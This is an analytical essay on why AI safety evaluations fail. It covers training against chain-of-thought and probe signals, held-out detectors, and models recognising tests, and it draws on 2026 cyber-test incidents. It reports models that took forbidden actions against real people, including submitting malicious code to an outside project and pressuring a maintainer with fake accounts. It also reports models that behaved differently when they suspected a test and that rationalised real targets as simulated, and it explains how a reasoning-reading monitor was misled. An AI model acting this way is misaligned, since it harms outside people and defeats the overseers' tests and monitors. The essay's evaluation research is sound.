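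The trial can't settle whether premature beats cause deaths. They may only be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case the proxy and the target had a shared cause. Or the beats may really contribute to deaths, while the drugs did more harm in some other way. In that second case, the effect of treatment on the target is

$$\Delta T = b\,\Delta P + d$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in the proxy, $b$ is the proxy's causal effect on the target, and $d$ is everything else the treatment does to the target. Evidence of a causal link tells us that $b$ isn't zero, but $d$ depends on the treatment, so it can't be learned by studying the proxy. In CAST, any lives that the drugs saved by suppressing beats were outnumbered by the deaths they caused in other ways.

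The same distinction applies to written reasoning. A model often uses its reasoning to work out what to do, so the reasoning can causally affect its behaviour. Even so, the penalty in Google's training run made that reasoning less informative about hacking. A probe that passes a steering test has the same weakness. If a developer trains a model to suppress the pattern that the probe detects, the model may lie less through that pattern but learn to lie in some other way.

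Other measurements may not reveal the harm either. The abstract of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that nonfatal problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were equally common with the drugs and the placebo. Doctors who watched only for these problems would have had no warning. The researchers discovered the danger because they counted deaths, the target outcome.

### Keeping the signal out of training

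Developers can keep a safety signal out of training and use it only to test finished models. MacDermott defends this approach with a calculation in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developer intends. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.

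If the developer trains on the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass it, the chance that the resulting model is aligned probably stays at about 10%. Training just turns misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. If the developer instead leaves training alone and discards every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 will pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting one passing model this way takes between five and six complete training runs on average.

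The two uses do differ, but the 50% figure depends on a strong test and a fair number of good ideas. MacDermott gives a less favourable case, in which only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass. Holding that test out of training raises the chance of an aligned model from 1% to only about 2%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott, objects that the attempts aren't independent, because the same people invent the ideas and the training runs share most of their data and methods. This matters a lot if developers keep trying until a model passes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but the developer now ends up with an aligned model only about 35% of the time. If no idea works, a misaligned model eventually passes anyway. A long series of failures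 is therefore a reason to doubt the model that finally passes.

The response also argues that training on a proxy can sometimes be the better choice. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the result would beat MacDermott's 50% even if the test became useless. That is possible, particularly if early training can shape a model before it is able to fake the test. But the test could no longer show that the share had risen, so the developer would need other evidence about the target to justify training on the signal.

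Keeping a signal back also works less well the more often developers use it, because they build new models from the ones that did well. In the earlier example, suppose a developer picks the best of 100 models, makes 100 variations on it with the same spread as before, and repeats this for five rounds. If the variations inherit the winner's errors, the score rises by about 12.5 in total and true safety by only 7.5, so the score is too high by 5, compared with 1 after one round. By then the models also score far above any that the developer used to measure the correlation of 0.6, so that correlation may no longer hold.

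This kind of leak is slower than training on the signal directly. MacDermott acknowledges that developers can overfit to a test they use only for selection, but says that in practice this is much less of a problem than overfitting in training. That seems right for a test used a few times, but it is much less reassuring for a benchmark that guides every decision for a year. Issues in Science and Technology likewise treats withheld data as necessary but temporary, and recommends that every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works.

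Signals can also enter training by accident, as happened at Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. This was at least the second such incident at the company. Public tests can also enter through the training data. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training set. Developers who promise to keep a signal separate therefore need accurate records of what each model trained on to know whether they have done so.

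Some researchers want a complete ban on training on a model's reasoning or internal activity. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a reply from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's answers but forbid it for its internals. The review favours training on some signals and keeping others for evaluation only.

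Training on some signals and reserving others seems more realistic than a complete ban, but it works only if the reserved signals don't fail in the same cases as the ones used in training. Two monitors that look for the same suspicious words are effectively one signal, and training against either will probably defeat both. Developers could test this on models with known hidden flaws by training against one detection method and holding out the others. They would then measure how much the bad behaviour fell and how much worse the other methods had become at catching what was left.

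## Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model with this ability can behave differently during a test without any further training, so keeping a signal out of training doesn't protect the signal from such a model.

Google Flu Trends had no counterpart to a model that recognises a test. People changed their searches because flu was in the news or because Google had changed its search page, not to mislead the estimate. Misleading it would have been hard anyway, because Google kept the queries secret. Secrecy protects an AI test less well, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen from its style or from flaws in the setup.

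The argument that this undermines safety evaluations has four premises:

1. Models can often tell a test from real use.
2. Their behaviour depends on that judgement.
3. The dependence makes their scores look better than their real conduct.
4. More held-out tests don't expose the problem, because they are tests too.

A little algebra shows how the premises fit together. Suppose a model takes a share $a$ of tests to be tests and mistakes a share $b$ of real tasks for tests. It misbehaves at rate $m_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $m_R$ when it thinks the task is real. If the tests otherwise resemble real tasks, then

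$$\text{measured rate} - \text{real rate} = (a - b)(m_T - m_R)$$

The first premise makes $a$ larger than $b$, the second makes the other bracket nonzero, and the third makes it negative. For example, a model might recognise 80% of tests and mistake 1% of real tasks for tests. If it misbehaved in 0.1% of the tasks it took for tests and 2% of the tasks it took to be real, testers would measure a misconduct rate of 0.48%, while the rate on real tasks would be 1.98%.

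The formula has no term for intent, so a model that had learned to be more careful with test-like prompts would produce the same gap as one trying to fool its testers.

### Telling a test from real use

Needham et al. (2025) found that frontier models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified the precise purpose of alignment tests.

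Researchers can also check whether a model's activations differ between tests and deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports results from linear probes trained on six models. In every model, the probe at the best layer separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. That is a modest result, especially since choosing the best layer inflates the score. A probe may also pick up differences in style that the model never uses to judge its situation.

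The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published more recent figures. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They searched the models' written reasoning for suspicion that the surroundings were fake, which they call simulation awareness, and for suspicion that someone was testing the model's alignment.

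In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified one 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards about the purpose of the evaluation. The share of runs in which it had suspected a test is probably between these figures, because a model can suspect something without writing it down, and being asked about the purpose may prompt a new suspicion.

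False alarms matter too, because the gap depends on $a - b$. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an addendum to GPT-6 Astra's system card, in which OpenAI reported simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. The two rates may not use the same definition, but a difference between 89% and 0.76% is hard to explain by definitions alone. The first premise therefore seems to hold for recent OpenAI models in simulated environments.

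Whether a model can recognise a test depends on the test as well as the model. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test trajectories that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real deployment data.

### Whether the judgement changes behaviour

To test the second premise, researchers have to change what the model takes its situation to be. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this by rerunning one task with a note before every prompt. The note told the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. This greatly reduced the measured bias and had some effect on almost all the models.

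Without the note, most models showed few or no clear signs of evaluation awareness. So although their behaviour depended on the judgement, $a$ was probably small, and the original scores may have been about right. The note could also have prompted the models to be careful rather than informed them about their situation. A control note announcing some other kind of scrutiny would help to separate these two effects.

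Steering experiments avoid that problem because they don't change the prompt. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who manipulated a model's internal representation of evaluation awareness and found that its compliance with harmful requests changed.

The evidence from AISI's own incident suggests the opposite. In July 2026, the institute was testing Mythos 5's cyber abilities with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and used fake accounts to pressure the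 maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so a natural explanation was that it took them for part of the exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested that explanation by using simulated tools to recreate the moment before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it carried on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still carried on in three of 25.

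If those answers reflect the judgement that Mythos 5 acted on, the second premise fails here, since recognising a real target didn't change what the model did. But a model may treat the same facts differently when asked about them directly than in the middle of a long task. The experiment shows that the model's actions didn't match its statements, but it can't show what the model believed while acting.

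Anthropic had already found something similar in separate incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber exercises (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from the point where the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the systems were real. The model went from writing that the target might be real in about 11% of replays to doing so in 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45%. It abandoned the original route only when the latest output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

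The behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, depended instead on whether it thought it had permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company and 75% of the time that it had authorization. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it engaged the target (69% of replays before, 67% after). A banner on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

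The two investigations' findings seem to conflict on whether a plain statement can stop Mythos 5, perhaps partly because of where the statement appeared. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI's additions were in a summary of past work, where they may have had less effect.

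### Better or worse than real conduct

The third premise is the weakest, because suspicion can shift a score in either direction. A model may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects an alignment test, or worse if it thinks its targets are fake and so nobody would get hurt.

The table gives AISI's results from the 100 simulated challenges. The second column is the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

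| Model | Attempted delivery | Called tool results fabricated | Main stated reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
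| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | practical obstacles |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% could overstate its real misconduct, since it usually wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Claude models' rates could be too low. They attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking was easier.

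Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents makes it even harder to tell whether models that recognise a test look better or worse than they are. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. This suggests that they would behave better in a situation they believed was real, and that the test makes them look worse than they are. In AISI's challenges, the same two models may look better than they are.

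Their rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic also counted steps such as faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke misconduct. But a standard margin for evaluation awareness can't correct a given model's score if it is unclear whether that score is too high or too low.

The real incidents complicate the charitable reading of Anthropic's result. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the model's incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated about 1% of the outputs as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

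In the notation above, $b$ was very high in that situation. If a model is as likely to call a real system simulated as it is to call a fake one simulated, $a - b$ is close to zero and the test score is about right, however the model behaves when it thinks it is in a simulation. For Mythos 5, this makes the excuse that it misbehaved in tests only because it thought they were fake much weaker.

A model may also claim that a system is simulated because it has already decided to attack it. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the answer "simulated". One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. Anthropic paused the record of its Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers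 that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% just after the model committed to its plan. It had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, although the evidence that the systems were real had not weakened.

Both organisations interpret this as reasoning biased towards finishing the task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Newer models attacked only after calling their environment simulated, but if this interpretation is right, that pattern is weak evidence that the belief caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, and the incidents support that recommendation.

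Some evidence suggests that the newer Claude models really have improved. Anthropic gave models the records of the real incidents and sampled each model's next step. In one incident, from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 100%. The records contain output from real systems, so they should show fewer signs of a simulation than an invented scenario would. In the record of a different incident, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. Each replay also covered only one step and began with another model's actions, so it is weak evidence of what the newer models would have done from the start.

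### What more tests can add

If the first three premises hold, running more tests of the same kind only measures the wrong rate more precisely. Kaur's formula for the value of a clean result leads to the same conclusion. If a dangerous model fails tests no more often than an acceptable one, passing more tests doesn't change the odds that a model is dangerous.

In April 2026, UK AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but the institute wrote that it could not rule out that the models were behaving differently because they were aware of the evaluation. Another hundred runs without sabotage in the same setting would not have ruled this out either.

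The 2026 incidents are a poor example of this problem, though, because Anthropic's earlier tests had left out a kind of situation, much as Google's data had left out flu outside winter. The pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this severe, but Anthropic had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs.

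The fourth premise is also too strong, because testers can learn from the differences between results if they can make some tests harder to recognise than others. In the invented example, the measured misconduct rate is 0.48% when the model recognises 80% of tests, and it would be 1.24% if the model recognised only 40%. Extending the line through those two points to zero recognition gives 2%, which is how often the model misbehaves when it takes a task to be real. This calculation requires a good estimate of how often the model recognises each test, including when it doesn't say so, and the tests must not differ in any other way that matters. Both conditions are hard to meet, but held-out tests can expose the problem if they vary in how recognisable they are.

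### Comparing tests with deployment records

The most direct remedy is to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review. It argues that staged deployment and live monitoring should therefore matter more than tests before release.

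After the first incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including those from tests and training runs, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

A grader can find the right record and still misjudge it by relying on the model's explanation. An Anthropic monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anyone comparing tests with deployment should therefore also grade the actions without the explanations, and should compare similar tasks. A low rate of misconduct in ordinary office work would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in an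 impossible cyber exercise.

Even a good comparison of this kind comes after the model is in use. The simulated deployments that Williams and colleagues ran partly avoid this problem, because a new model continues real conversations before its release, so most of the text it sees is genuine. Agents are harder to test this way because they act through tools, and somebody has to invent the results of actions that never took place.

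### Making tests more realistic

The trajectories by Souly and colleagues show that realistic tests are possible, but small details can give a test away. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. Anthropic describes a different giveaway in its simulations, where a language model writes the messages from supposed people and they can sound like it.

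Tests on real systems are the most realistic and the most dangerous. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI tested models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to see what they could do, which is how Mythos 5 came to target a real maintainer. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, so the institute now has to imitate the real systems it used to connect to.

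Tests also have to become more realistic as models improve, because later models may recognise a test that current ones don't. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

### Varying what the model takes the situation to be

Experiments that change the model's judgement are the best remedy for the second and third premises, because they measure $m_T - m_R$ directly instead of trying to hide the test. They also take little work, since the note in *Value Leakage* was a single sentence and most developers could add one like it to their existing benchmarks. If the score changes a lot, developers know that it depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

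A score that doesn't change is harder to interpret, because the model may not have believed what it read. Anthropic handled this well in its replays. It checked that the added evidence had changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its target before concluding that the evidence had not changed what the model did. That check has a weakness, because what a model writes about its situation can depend on who it expects to read it. When Anthropic described a follow-up question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers in which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

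Telling a model that a test is real is less convincing than telling it that it is being tested, because only the second claim is true. The most useful experiment on the newer Claude models would be to run AISI's 100 challenges again after using steering or better simulation to reduce the models' suspicion that they are in an alignment test. If Opus 5.5 still never attacked, that would be much better evidence of good conduct than its first result.
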